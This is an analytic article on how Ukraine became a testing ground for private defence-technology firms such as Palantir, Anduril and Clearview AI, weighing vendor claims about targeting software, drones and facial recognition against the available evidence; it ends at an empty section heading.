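# Ukraine as a testing ground for private defense-AI and technology firms

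## How Ukraine became a testing ground for private military technology

Private technology firms have taken part in the war in Ukraine since the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion, which began in February 2022. They have supplied the Ukrainian state with software, communications, data storage and drones, often free or at a loss. Ukraine has been described as a testing ground, or "war lab", because firms try out and improve their products in combat there, at the invitation of Ukrainian ministers. Three American suppliers are among the best known. Palantir makes data-analysis software that Ukrainian forces use to help choose targets. Clearview AI runs a facial-recognition search, which compares a photograph with a database of faces and returns the most likely matches. SpaceX operates Starlink, a satellite internet service that Ukraine's military relies on.

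In 2022 Ukraine had about 300,000 technology workers, many of whom had worked for American companies. But it needed protection against Russian cyberattacks, a safe place for government data, internet connections that would survive the fighting, and more drones. Wagstaff (2023) recounted in *New Model Army* that the Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2 drone served Ukraine well in the first months but became less useful as Russia improved its air defences and jamming. In *How Tech Giants Turned Ukraine Into an AI War Lab*, the journalist Vera Bergengruen (2024) listed what arrived from abroad: cloud and cyber services from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, Starlink terminals, Clearview's software, and many experimental drones, cameras and jamming kits from arms makers and startups.

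Some of these products directly support targeting, which means finding, identifying and choosing what to strike, and passing its position to a weapon crew. Soldiers call the whole sequence, from detecting a target to striking it and checking the result, the kill chain. It is often delayed because reports pass through dozens of systems that cannot share data quickly, and commanders may wait hours or days to act, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). A battle-management system is software meant to reduce that delay by showing commanders reports, drone video and unit positions on a shared map. Ukraine has its own, called Delta.

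### From accepting help to inviting firms

At first nobody in Kyiv was choosing among the offers. "In the beginning there was no process. There was chaos," Alex Bornyakov told Bergengruen. Bornyakov was deputy to Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister of digital transformation, who had spent the first weeks of the war lobbying technology companies on Twitter. By the summer of 2022 the two had decided that Ukraine needed a technology sector, modeled on Israel's, that could help win the war and support the economy afterwards.

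Ukrainian officials tried out a new pitch in July 2022 at the Ukraine Recovery Conference in Lugano, Switzerland. Bornyakov said the best way to help Ukraine was to invest in it, and summed up the message as "it's not about donations". Silicon Valley investors responded with a fund for Ukrainian startups, which one of its founding partners said was not a charity. Fedorov's ministry extended tax breaks for defence-technology companies and sent trade missions to London, San Francisco, Davos and Dubai. When Bergengruen interviewed Fedorov in autumn 2023, the wartime appeal for help had become an ambition to make Ukraine "the world's tech R&D lab".

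The ministry needed a way to sort the many inventors and companies that came forward, so in 2023 it set up Brave1, a government platform through which developers propose, fund and test military technology. By early 2024 Brave1 had received more than 1,145 submissions, and Fedorov's office said that soldiers were testing hundreds of them on the battlefield. By the end of 2025 the platform had registered nearly 4,900 developments from more than 2,350 developers, according to ArmyInform's *Accounting Chamber* (2025). Brave1 also has an online catalogue from which military units can buy directly. In November 2026 the catalogue listed over 5,000 products, according to Ukrinform's *Україна представила свої оборонні технології на NATO Edge 26* (2026). Dengi.ua's *Ракети, дрони та штучний інтелект* (2026) reported more than 1,000 grants and 6.2 billion hryvnias of funding since 2023.

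These figures measure activity rather than results. ArmyInform reported that Ukraine's state auditors found the grants had sped up development and had a practical effect on the battlefield. The auditors' job is to look for problems, which makes their approval more credible, but ArmyInform got the finding from Fedorov, whose ministry had overseen the programme.

Brave1 at first served mainly Ukrainian developers. In July 2025 it opened a scheme for foreign companies, "Test in Ukraine". A company sends its product and gives some online training, then Ukrainian forces try the product out and write a report, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Ukraine offers its front line as test bed for foreign weapons* (2025). The German arms maker Diehl completed the first trial, of a ground robot, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Becomes Real-Time Lab for Global Military Innovation*. Defensemirror.com's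 *Some 45 Foreign Firms Apply To Test Weapons in Ukraine* (2025) reported that 45 foreign firms had applied within a month. By May 2026 hundreds had applied and dozens were running tests, Brave1's chief executive, Andrii Hrytseniuk, said in Business Insider's *Western arms makers are lining up to test their weapons* (2026).

Accounts differ on where products in the "Test in Ukraine" scheme are tested. Early coverage described testing on the front line. Business Insider later reported that firms with a permit have their products evaluated at a proving ground in near-combat conditions and then get advice from soldiers, but only some receive data from front-line use. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence also described the conditions as close to combat when it presented the scheme to NATO allies in November 2026. A product can therefore go through the scheme without being used in combat.

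In June 2026 the Ukrainian cabinet approved rules for joint grant competitions with allied countries, with a first budget of more than €100 million, and every winning project must go through "Test in Ukraine", according to *Новые правила разработки оружия в Украине с партнерами*. The same summer Brave1 opened a separate route for the largest foreign arms companies and signed agreements with Airbus and Saab, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *One billion for explosives, low-cost missiles, and agreements with Airbus and Saab*.

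### What each side gets

Fedorov, who had become defence minister by 2026 and left the post by that August, called the arrangement "win-win cooperation" after meeting Palantir's chief executive in May 2026. Ukraine first gained the tools themselves, and then investment. Brave1 helped attract more than $100 million of private capital in 2025, according to *Brave1 launches new grant programme for Ukrainian component manufacturers*. The largest gain is an arms industry with customers abroad. OSW's *Build with Ukraine* (2026) describes a programme of the same name, started in June 2025, in which Ukrainian firms contribute skilled staff and know-how to joint ventures, and European partners contribute capital, factories and the certificates that give access to EU markets. A year later, Ukrainian companies had signed at least 47 agreements for joint projects, according to The Insider's *One foot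 in NATO* (2026). In July 2026 the government approved a procedure for exporting Ukrainian weapons to partner countries, Janes (2026) reported.

Ukraine gives firms combat data and access to captured weapons that no peacetime customer could provide. Since March 2026, a state portal has offered allied governments and defence companies more than two million hours of combat drone footage, according to *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026). Another Ukrainian platform, Trophylab, lets approved outsiders study captured Russian and North Korean weapons, even if doing so destroys them. *Trophylab* (Chapple, 2026) reports that the platform had admitted 376 foreign companies and agencies by October 2026.

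Companies also change their products quickly in response to soldiers' complaints. Occam Industries, a British startup that writes AI software for drones, came to Ukraine with European-made aircraft. The software worked in early tests, but the aircraft did not suit the front, so Brave1 introduced Occam to Ukrainian manufacturers, whose drones now run its software. Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, told Bergengruen that Ukrainian engineers had "definitely made our product a lot better."

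Firms also gain reputation, because they can sell a product as "battle-tested", meaning that soldiers have used it in combat. Deborah Fairlamb, whose fund invests in Ukrainian startups, told Bergengruen that visitors to one European defence conference ignored any product "unless it had Tested in Ukraine stamped on it". Fairlamb has an interest in saying so, but Hrytseniuk also presents the label as a benefit of the scheme. Ukraine has learned how valuable this access is to firms. After meeting officials in Kyiv, a senior Palantir executive described their new attitude as "you're lucky to be here."

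Western firms sometimes gain more from these tests than Ukraine does. Oleksii Vyskub, Ukraine's first deputy defence minister, told Business Insider that Ukrainian makers often update their drones every three months, and that he could think of only one Western company able to keep that pace. A slower firm can still get a test report and a selling point, even though Ukraine may be left with a drone designed for jamming methods that have since changed.

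### Time's account of the "AI war lab"

The phrase "AI war lab" comes from the headline of Bergengruen's Time cover story, published on 8 February 2024. (Time's November 2023 article on Clearview is a separate piece.) Bergengruen travelled from Poland to Kyiv with a Palantir employee in autumn 2023 to report there, and met more than a dozen Ukrainian officials, several of whom demonstrated their software. The story also draws on interviews with company executives, investors and outside experts.

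Bergengruen's central claim is that Palantir had embedded itself in the daily work of a wartime government to an unprecedented degree. More than half a dozen Ukrainian agencies were using its products, for work ranging from targeting to mine clearance, and Ukraine was not paying for them. Bergengruen also described a wider market in which Ukrainian officials advertised the battlefield and firms used it to improve their products and their image. The reporting is strong evidence of how the arrangement worked and what each party wanted from it, because the people who made the deals described them on the record. It is much weaker evidence of what the tools achieved, because the figures came from the companies and from officials who were promoting the partnership, and a demonstration on a laptop cannot establish how a tool changed the fighting.

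Bergengruen quoted people who doubted the enterprise or worried about its consequences. Rita Konaev, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, pointed out that most companies in Ukraine say they share the national-security goals of the United States, and asked "what happens when they don't?" The worry is that nothing guarantees a firm's aims will keep matching a government's. A company that gave its product for free can change its terms or sell to someone else. Matthew Ford of the Swedish Defence University had asked Wagstaff a related question about the technology: "Once it's out there, where does it go next?"

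Steve Blank, a technology veteran who co-founded a national-security innovation centre at Stanford University, gave one reason that question is hard to answer. In earlier wars, he said, most critical technologies came from government-funded laboratories. In Ukraine, for the first time, most are commercial products that already have a market. A government can attach conditions to research it pays for, but it has less control over a product that a company developed with its own money and can sell to many customers.

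Bill LaPlante, then the Pentagon official in charge of buying weapons, doubted that the technology mattered much. "The tech bros aren't helping us too much," he told a defence conference in November 2023, as Ukraine's counteroffensive stalled and both armies fought mainly with artillery and tanks. His remark is a useful counter to vendors' sales claims, but the stalled offensive does not prove that the software was useless, because the offensive might have gone worse without it. Neither LaPlante's doubt nor the vendors' confidence can be tested by rerunning the war without the product.

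### What combat can show about a product

When a Ukrainian unit with new equipment does well, it is hard to tell whether the reason is the equipment, the crew, the weather, or a Russian mistake. A medical trial measures a drug's effect by comparing patients who take it with similar patients who do not, but an army fighting for survival is unlikely to withhold a promising drone from half its units to make such a comparison.

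Companies tend to report their performance in Ukraine as counts. The American firm Shield AI says its V-BAT drone flew more than 35 missions in Ukraine in 2025 and identified more than 200 Russian targets, according to Fortune (2025). A buyer cannot tell from these counts how many aircraft the firm lost, or how many of those targets a cheaper drone would have found. The same article reports that V-BAT passed rigorous Ukrainian jamming tests in 2024, after eight months of changes. This is better evidence because the customer set the test and the drone could have failed it.

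Even a fair test result goes out of date, because Russia changes its jamming and Ukraine changes its drones. A success in spring may be a poor guide to performance in autumn, and the version on sale may no longer be the one that was tested.

Combat is better at exposing failure, and the American arms maker Anduril Industries is a well-documented case. Its founder, Palmer Luckey, said Anduril had had hardware in Ukraine "since the second week of the war" (Michigan Public, 2024). He later said its Altius drones, which can carry explosives or fly surveillance missions, had destroyed "hundreds of millions of dollars worth of Russian targets". In November 2025, Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* contrasted such statements with accounts from more than a dozen interviewees, including former staff, military officials and people who worked with drones at the front.

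Early in the war Anduril sent Ukraine about 40 Ghosts, reconnaissance drones that look like miniature helicopters. Four people told Reuters that the first model struggled against Russian electronic warfare and frustrated the soldiers who flew it. A person with direct knowledge said the company had misjudged how terrain and satellite-navigation jamming could throw a flight off course. Anduril redesigned the drone and delivered the new model, Ghost X, to the front in December 2023. In January 2025 a Ghost X spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during a US Army exercise in Germany. That November two of Anduril's Altius drones crashed in US Air Force tests in Florida, one after falling 8,000 feet.

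Anduril did not deny the failures. Its spokesperson called them isolated examples among hundreds of tests and said that "everyone was having problems" with jamming at the start of the war. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* summarises the company's longer reply, which conceded that "we do fail … a lot" and presented failure as its method, in which engineers work beside Ukrainian units, watch what breaks, and fix it. The company said that both Altius and Ghost had struggled early on, under jamming that cut the hit rates of many drones to between 10 and 15 percent. It traced the German crash to a fault it had since fixed, and said that Ghost X later met new standards in Ukraine and in American electronic-warfare tests. It also accused reporters of picking out anomalies.

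Much of this reply is reasonable. Two crashes reveal little about reliability without the number of flights, and Reuters could not establish how many Altius tests had failed. The early Ghost's problems also do not show that Ghost X is a bad aircraft. If the redesign worked, testing in Ukraine had the benefit that Ukrainian ministers claim for it. But the evidence that the redesign worked comes largely from Anduril. The company cited more than 2,000 hours of Altius flights without giving their results, and said that an American brigade with Ghost X had performed "300 percent more effectively" against its opponents in training than units without it. The second figure at least offers a comparison, but it comes from an exercise and means little without a definition of "effectively".

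Independent evidence from Ukraine is limited and mixed. Fedorov said in November 2024 that 96 percent of the million drones sent to the front that year were Ukrainian-made, which suggests a small role for Western suppliers, although that figure gives a cheap disposable drone the same weight as a long-range one. Britain's Defence Ministry, which had arranged a £30 million contract for Altius drones, told Reuters that the Ukrainian navy was satisfied with them, but this was a buyer relaying a user's opinion. The Ukrainian armed forces, who are best placed to know how the drones performed, declined to comment because Ukrainian law treats the effectiveness of weapons as a state secret. Soldiers have used both the Ghost drone that jamming defeated and its successor in the war, but a foreign buyer who wants to know how much better the successor is has to rely mostly on Anduril.

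## Palantir: targeting software and battlefield data

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, crossed from Poland into Ukraine on foot on 1 June 2022 with five colleagues. The next day he met President Volodymyr Zelensky in the bunker of the presidential palace and offered to open an office in Kyiv and supply software for Ukraine's defence. He was the first head of a major Western company to meet Zelensky since the invasion, according to Bergengruen. Palantir had long done government work. The CIA's venture-capital arm was an early investor, and the company's customers included the Pentagon, the FBI and the US immigration-enforcement agency.

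Ukraine got the software free, but by early 2024 partner countries had contributed tens of millions to offset Palantir's spending, according to the company's earnings data. In autumn 2023, fewer than a dozen local employees in Kyiv worked directly with Ukrainian officials, adapting the software to the war and guiding the company through the bureaucracy. Palantir also hoped to improve its reputation. Amnesty International had accused it of playing down its human-rights responsibilities, and said its tools had helped government agencies find and arrest migrants. Josh Harris, a Palantir vice president, told Bergengruen that people had preconceptions about the company but that its products worked.

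Ukrainian ministries also use the software away from the battlefield. The Ministry of Economy, which announced a partnership agreement in *Automation of demining processes and the use of AI* (2024), uses it to work out where clearing mines would do the most good. Prosecutors use it to link reports of war crimes to satellite images, troop movements and videos Ukrainians have posted online. Andriy Kostin, then prosecutor-general, said in a press article republished by Palantir (2023) that analysing so much evidence would be "virtually impossible without modern IT solutions". Education officials have dashboards that show air-raid alerts, power cuts and how long pupils would need to reach a shelter.

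### From sensor to strike

Targeting starts with collecting information. Ukrainian officials learned to use MetaConstellation, a Palantir tool that draws on commercial satellites, drones and other sensors to show enemy positions and equipment on a near real-time map (see also Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). Radar can penetrate cloud, thermal images can reveal artillery fire, and people on the ground send in reports.

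Palantir's software then combines this picture with classified government data, some of it from allies. Gotham, the company's main platform for armies and intelligence agencies, finds connections between records. In an example from The Insider, it might link vehicle movements to a satellite image and an intelligence report that had seemed unrelated. Palantir advertises Gotham as an "AI-powered kill chain", but public accounts describe the product in general and give little detail about which functions Ukraine uses.

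Next, AI models suggest which enemy positions to strike and how. An officer decides whether to act and passes the position to commanders in the field. After the strike, the result goes back into the system as data, and Palantir claims that its models improve each time.

The evidence is strongest that the software gathers and combines data. Ukrainian officials and Palantir both describe this process, and Bergengruen watched a Palantir engineer do it in Kyiv. The same demonstration is the main evidence that the software suggests targets. It showed that the software can produce options, but not how often officers accept them or how often they are wrong. Palantir says its models learn from each strike, but it has not published figures comparing their accuracy before and after.

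Fedorov, then defence minister, said on 12 May 2026 that Palantir's technology was used in planning strikes deep inside Russia, according to Meduza's *Palantir CEO visits Kyiv* (2026). On 31 May CNN reported from a Ukrainian military intelligence unit that plans such strikes. According to Khomenko's summary of that report, *Inside Ukraine's Palantir-Powered AI War Room Guiding Drone Strikes Deep Into Russia*, operators were using a Palantir platform called PRISMA, which records where Russian forces intercepted earlier drones, which areas their radar covers and which routes the drones flew. It uses these records to identify likely gaps in the air defences and calculate new routes. Operators can change flight plans during a mission.

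This is better evidence that results return to the system as data, because outside reporters saw a working command post. But the intelligence agency chose what to show them, and a map of routes doesn't show how many more drones got through because of the software. It is also unclear how much of the work PRISMA does. The unit's commander, callsign Vector, told CNN that "our own software" lets his people handle thousands of drones at once, according to prm.ua. He may have meant a Ukrainian program running alongside PRISMA. Vector also described sending hundreds of decoys that look like missiles on Russian radar, so the decoys could contribute as much to a successful raid as the choice of route.

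### "Most of the targeting in Ukraine"

On 1 February 2023, Karp said Palantir was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". A spokesperson added that the software helped Ukraine target tanks and artillery, for instance (Dastin, 2023). Neither gave a number of strikes or defined "targeting".

The meaning of the claim depends heavily on which strikes are counted. If Palantir's software contributed one satellite image to a commander's map, the company might count every strike planned with that map. A stricter count would include only strikes where the software identified the target and an officer acted on its suggestion. To check the claim, an outsider would need Ukraine's strike records showing how each target was found, and would have to decide whether to count targets that a drone pilot spotted through the drone's own camera. Ukraine has not published such records. *Private Tech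 Companies, the State, and the New Character of War* (Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues, 2025), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, notes that independent verification of the claim "remains limited".

Delta, Ukraine's own battle-management system, is a good reason to doubt the broad form of the claim. It began as a digital map and is now a set of programs that most of the Ukrainian military uses, from frontline soldiers to senior commanders. Both systems could contribute to one strike, for example if an analyst found a target with Palantir's software and a unit received the target's position through Delta. But if most units share battlefield information through Delta, Palantir cannot be solely responsible for most of the targeting.

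Karp has since made a more modest claim. UNITED24 Media's *Palantir's AI Vision Meets Its Strongest Test in Ukraine* (2026) reports that, in an interview on 12 May 2026, he praised Ukraine's targeting system and said that "parts of that system are us, but a large part was built by them". He was speaking in Kyiv to a government-backed Ukrainian outlet, so he had reason to be generous to his hosts, but this claim still fits the evidence better than his earlier one. The earlier claim may have been more accurate in early 2023, when Ukraine depended more on outside software, but there is no public data to settle this.

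The 2023 version of Karp's claim still circulates, including among Palantir's critics. An article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Palantir allegedly enables Israel's AI targeting amid Israel's war in Gaza* notes that Palantir does not disclose operational details, then cites Karp's unverified claim about Ukraine as an indication of how powerful the company's tools might be in Gaza.

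### The Dataroom and the footage portal

Combat produces records that developers can use to train AI models. Training a model to recognise attack drones in the night sky requires many examples of such drones, filmed or tracked in different conditions. In January 2026, Brave1 and Palantir announced the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure workspace where developers can train and test models on military data.

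The first task was to improve interceptor drones, which destroy Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia launches in large numbers. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said that month that Russia could make more than 400 Shahed-type drones a day. Fedorov argued that stopping thousands of them required interceptors that could find and identify targets on their own. Officials aimed to identify every aerial target and intercept at least 95 percent, but they have not published figures showing how much the Dataroom has contributed to meeting those goals.

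At the launch, only Ukrainian companies had access, mainly because the data is so sensitive, Gosselin-Malo reported. In May, Fedorov said more than 100 companies were training over 80 models. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* (2026) also reported that more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access by 11 June.

The portal that has offered drone footage to allied governments and companies since March 2026 appears to be separate from the Dataroom. It serves foreign users, while published accounts of the Dataroom describe Ukrainian ones, and UNITED24 Media describes sharing data with allies as a further step. Fedorov blurred the distinction after meeting Karp in May, when he said that "partners" could train models on real data from the war. He did not make clear whether he meant Ukrainian developers, foreign companies or Palantir itself.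 Some of the same recordings may be available through both services, since UNITED24 Media says Ukraine is starting to share "parts of that data" abroad.

The distinction matters to a dispute over what Palantir gets from the arrangement. Valeriy Markus, a soldier and popular blogger, complained that Ukrainians were "paying with blood for data" that someone else could turn into money and influence. In dev.ua's *I see a disturbing picture*, he asked whether Ukraine gave away a strategic asset in exchange for free use of a program, and who now holds the rights to the data. He conceded that he lacked full information. In September 2026 the Ukrainian weapons maker Fire Point went further and compared the free transfer of data to Ukraine's surrender of its nuclear weapons in the 1990s, according to 24 Kanal's *Слили просто так* (2026).

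The comparison is only partly fair, because Ukraine keeps its data after someone else copies it, unlike a country that gives up a warhead. But Ukraine can lose exclusive access, which is worth something if it wants to exchange the data for weapons, investment or political support. As a Ukrainian arms maker, Fire Point also benefits commercially when foreign firms cannot learn from the same records.

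The critics are right that the Dataroom's terms are secret. EconoTimes reported in November that public releases disclose neither the data rights nor the commercial terms. Palantir says its clients own their data, according to IBTimes UK's *Palantir News* (2026). That would settle who owns the recordings, but not whether Palantir may keep a model trained on them or use what its engineers learned in a product for another army. The contract may forbid both, or Ukraine may have knowingly accepted them in exchange for free software.

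Britain has been more open on this point. Its defence ministry told Parliament that it would own all data "used and developed" in the Palantir software it deploys, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK says military data remains sovereign under Palantir deal*. The word "developed" suggests that ownership extends to what the software produces. But two anonymous senior engineers working with the ministry still called the company a national security threat in Young and Cadwalladr (2026), *‘It beggars belief’*. Experts in the same article argue that a firm with access to enough data can build its own picture of a country, and even infer state secrets, without owning any of it. This is a warning about what Palantir could do, not evidence that it has done so. A published ownership clause would help Ukraine, but an independent check on what the company can see and keep would help more.

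### Who answers for a mistaken strike

Bienvenue and colleagues argue more broadly that authority is moving from the state to the firm. Arms makers have long sold weapons to states, and many are publicly traded, but a company like Palantir keeps proprietary control of systems that an army uses to make decisions. They worry about this control rather than private profit. The army depends on the company to explain and maintain the software, and may lack the expertise to judge it. The company's market value also depends on looking successful in war, which can give it different interests from the state it serves. In their view, decisions about civilian deaths remain political but increasingly pass through "opaque corporate algorithms".

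They also doubt that more data necessarily makes targeting more accurate. Models find patterns and probabilities, and can treat a misleading social media post as fact. An officer who sees the resulting target on a clean map may not realise how weak the evidence is.

Karp told UNITED24 Media that a military system must control who sees information and in what context, and must let humans "up to the last moment … pull the plug". Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which Ukraine has ratified, requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. A commander still has this duty when a program suggests the target. The state is responsible for what its armed forces do and may owe compensation for violations.

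Suppose software marks a building as an ammunition depot because trucks keep stopping there at night, but the trucks belong to an aid group. An officer approves a strike and civilians die. An honest mistake after proper checks may not break the law, so investigators would need to know what the officer saw, what else he could have checked, and why the software ranked the building so highly. The army can answer the first two questions but may need Palantir to answer the third. Because Palantir's terms with Ukraine are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether Ukraine could demand an explanation, require a correction or make the company share the cost.

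The Carnegie argument is persuasive about explanation and correction, but weaker about who makes the decision. Bienvenue and colleagues do not identify a Ukrainian strike in which the software replaced an officer's judgement, and they acknowledge that Ukraine has kept some sovereign control through Delta. Karp's assurance is also incomplete, because the power to stop a strike protects civilians only if the officer has the time and information to see that something is wrong.

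Ukraine has continued to build alternatives. In July 2026 a research institute of its armed forces presented Marichka, a closed AI system for military planning that works on similar principles to ChatGPT. Commanders of brigades and regiments spend six to twelve hours preparing a decision from about 20 documents, and the institute expects Marichka to do this work in minutes, according to ForUA's *В Україні створили ШІ для потреб армії* (2026). The system is supposed to compare the strength of the two sides, forecast supplies and losses, and model the fighting on an interactive map. The commander would still make the final decision, as Tvoe Misto's *ШІ замість годин аналізу* (2026) also stresses.

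*Ukraine's new Marichka AI targets the one layer of its war stack* (Amir, 2026) presents Marichka as a challenge to the part of Ukraine's military software that Palantir still holds. That may be right, but preparing a brigade's plan differs from routing drones around Russian radar, and the time savings are still forecasts. Owning the system would give Ukraine the right to inspect and change it but would not ensure that Marichka's forecasts are correct. Commanders could also trust a Ukrainian program too much, just as they could an American one.

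### Business and backlash abroad

Palantir won important customers after it began working in Ukraine. Israel's defence ministry agreed in January 2024 to use Palantir's technology for "war-related missions". In 2025, NATO signed a €480 million deal for the Maven Smart System, the company's military data and targeting software, according to Fox and Lion's *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (2026). An investigation led by the Dutch outlet Follow the Money found that Palantir held €1.4 billion of contracts across Europe, as Brommersma and Cadwalladr (2026) report in *‘A new kind of power’*. Its work in Ukraine probably helped with these sales, since Palantir could point to daily use of its software in a large war. But the company had served the Pentagon and intelligence agencies for years, so it might have won some of the contracts anyway.

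Doubts about the company have grown too. France and Germany opted out of NATO's Maven system, and France built its own, called Arcadia. In October 2026, when restrictions on Ukraine's satellite internet made governments nervous about American suppliers, the journalist Rory Cellan-Jones warned against leaving vital infrastructure to companies from a country that may not share one's interests (*Ukraine Shows Why We Can't Trust Palantir*, 2026). Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British and European business, responded to such fears by saying that neither the company nor the US government could switch off NATO's Maven. Ukraine's terms are undisclosed and may be different. Even a system that nobody can switch off remotely may lose value over time if its maker stops updating it.

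In November, Mosley said that supporting Ukraine had become controversial in the United States, while Palantir's support for Israel was drawing criticism in Europe (Mukhina, 2026, *$400 billion US tech giant helping Ukraine is now facing backlash*). At the end of the month, Karp called many European decision-makers "half idiots" (MOZ, 2026, *US-Software*) and accused officials of recklessness for turning away from American technology (Oren, 2026, *Palantir's clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty*).

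## Clearview AI: facial recognition in wartime

Clearview AI, founded in 2017, sells its facial-recognition search mainly to police forces and government agencies. Each likely match comes with a link to the web page where the software found the picture. Ukraine has had free access since March 2022 and has used the tool to identify the dead and people with false or no identity papers.

Clearview uses crawlers, programs that copy pictures of faces from public web pages, to fill its database, according to the British Upper Tribunal's decision in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). An algorithm turns each face into a template, a list of numbers describing its features. Two photographs of the same person should produce similar lists, so when a user uploads a new picture, the software makes a template of it and looks for the closest ones in the database. The results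 are only likely matches. Someone still has to judge whether the two faces belong to the same person, and the web page linked to a match may give the wrong name.

Clearview's database held more than 10 billion photographs in early 2022, according to Security Affairs, and the company now claims more than 60 billion. About two billion of the photographs held in 2022 came from Russian sites, including the social network VKontakte, and these made the tool useful to Ukraine. Chief executive Hoan Ton-That said in Bergengruen's *Ukraine’s ‘Secret Weapon’ Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company* (2023) that a state has fingerprints and DNA for its own citizens, "but you don't have a database of your enemies." Ukrainian police were unlikely to have a file on a conscript from Siberia, but Clearview might have his photographs from VKontakte.

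### How its use spread

Days after the invasion, Ton-That wrote to Ukrainian officials offering free access and training. He demonstrated the tool to defence officials over Zoom in early March 2022, and two weeks later he trained 85 members of the National Police. Ton-That recalled that halfway through that session, one trainee shared his screen to show he had already identified two dead Russian soldiers. The border guards, the Crimean prosecutor's office and the State Bureau of Investigation then asked for access too.

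Like Palantir, Clearview hoped that letting Ukraine use its software for free would improve its reputation, which had suffered since the New York Times revealed in 2020 how it collected its photographs. In April 2023 Ton-That visited Kyiv, where officials gave him wine, vodka and military medals. He said in Ukrinform's *Every photo in the World Wide Web is a clue* (2023) that 14 agencies were by then using the software and that the company was considering Ukraine as "a test site for our new products".

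Bergengruen's Time article of 14 November 2023 gives the fullest account of how Ukraine used Clearview. It reports that more than 1,500 officials in 18 agencies were using the tool, which had helped them identify more than 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials. The article names no source for these numbers. Clearview itself provided the figure of at least 350,000 searches in 20 months. Igor Ponochovnyi, head of the Crimean prosecutor's office, said his staff had used the tool to identify 198 abducted Ukrainian children.

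The figures for searches and identifications are hard to reconcile. If each search concerned one person, about two in three would have identified a different Russian, leaving 120,000 for everything else Ukraine did with the tool, including searches that failed. Clearview's search count is a minimum, so the real success rate may have been lower. Officials may also have counted people they identified mostly by other means. Because it is unclear how they confirmed matches, it is safer to treat the 230,000 as names the software helped to suggest than as proven identifications.

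### Different uses, different stakes

Identifying the dead was among Clearview's first uses in Ukraine. Russia denied that its troops were suffering heavy casualties, so Ukraine's interior ministry set up a website where anyone could search for dead Russian soldiers by name. Clearview helped identify them. By November 2023 the site listed more than 71,000 Russians. In areas Ukraine had retaken, police also used the software to identify bodies found without documents, sometimes with the help of a tattoo. A wrong name can cause a family terrible distress, but investigators usually have time to look for other evidence.

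Officials have much less time at checkpoints. Ton-That told Ukrinform that officials had used the tool on people who moved between regions with fake documents. A false match there could lead to an innocent traveller's arrest or worse. The search can also help the person being checked. Police told the company they had used it to identify more than a thousand citizens who had lost their papers.

Prosecutors used Clearview to find suspects, including people who committed crimes in Bucha, a town near Kyiv where Russian troops killed civilians. For years Ponochovnyi's office had been unable to name the low-ranking members of a militia that helped Russia occupy Crimea. With Clearview it quickly identified more than 70, and the authorities could arrest them when they entered Ukrainian-held territory. A Clearview match is a lead, like the connections Palantir's software finds in war-crimes evidence,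 and a court can test it before anyone is convicted.

The search for abducted children is probably the easiest use to defend. The prosecutors compared pictures of missing children with family photographs on Russian social media. They confirmed that the 198 children were in Russia or occupied territory, and identified the adoptive parents. Bergengruen does not say how many of these children have come home, but finding them was a necessary step toward their return. A mistaken match would also do less harm here than at a checkpoint, as long as someone checked it before telling the family.

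The State Bureau of Investigation used Clearview to identify Ukrainian business owners who kept working with Russian companies after the invasion. A photograph may show who met whom, but not what they agreed or whether it was a crime. The bureau also used Clearview to identify drug dealers. That may be good police work, but the wartime emergency doesn't justify it because it is unrelated to the invasion.

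### The 99.85 percent claim

Ukrinform asked Ton-That whether the software had ever identified someone wrongly. He replied that it was 99.85 percent accurate, and that even when the first identification was incorrect, it helped to find the right person. He did not say how many errors there had been or which test produced the figure. He said Clearview ranked first among Western developers and second in the world, which suggests that the figure comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government laboratory that tests and ranks face-recognition algorithms.

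In these tests the laboratory already knows who is in each photograph, so it can count how often an algorithm finds the right person among millions. Many of the pictures are police mugshots or visa photographs, taken from the front in good light. An algorithm that does well on them may do much worse on a corpse, because swelling, burns and closed eyes change the features that the template records. A blurred still from a video has less detail to compare. Some soldiers have never had a picture online, so a search for them can return only strangers who look like them, or nothing. A database of billions of faces contains many such lookalikes.

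Leonid Tymchenko, Ukraine's deputy interior minister, told Bergengruen that the software often identified dead soldiers from grainy pictures, even when their faces were partly burned. His account is good evidence that the tool can work on damaged faces, but weak evidence of how often it fails, because a social media profile with a name and home town can look convincing even when it belongs to the wrong man.

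Ukraine ran so many searches that even the advertised accuracy would leave many errors. For illustration, an error rate of 0.15 percent over 350,000 searches would give 525 wrong results. This is not an estimate of the real number, which could be much higher if many of the photographs were poor. Not every wrong result would lead to a misidentification, since the software can also fail to find a person who is in the database, and officials would catch some of the false matches.

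Albert Fox Cahn, who directed the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project in New York, told Reuters that a mismatch could lead to civilian deaths, just as police use of the technology had led to unfair arrests. He was referring to checkpoints and battle, according to Security Affairs. Ton-That replied that nobody should use Clearview as the only source of identification, according to Tech Newsday's *Ukraine Deploys Clearview AI’s Facial Recognition* (2022). He later told Ukrinform that Ukrainian users checked their information carefully.

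His advice is sensible, but it is hardest to follow at a checkpoint. An investigator can spend weeks looking for a second piece of evidence, while a soldier with a queue of cars may be running the search because the driver's papers are missing or look false. Neither Bergengruen nor Ukrinform reported a death caused by a false match, so Cahn's warning remains a prediction. But such a case might never become public. Asked how the government would use the tool, Mykhailo Fedorov, then digital minister, answered that "most of these use cases would not be public", according to Biometric Update's *Miami police use Clearview's facial recognition in shoplifting investigations*.

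### The dead, their families and prisoners

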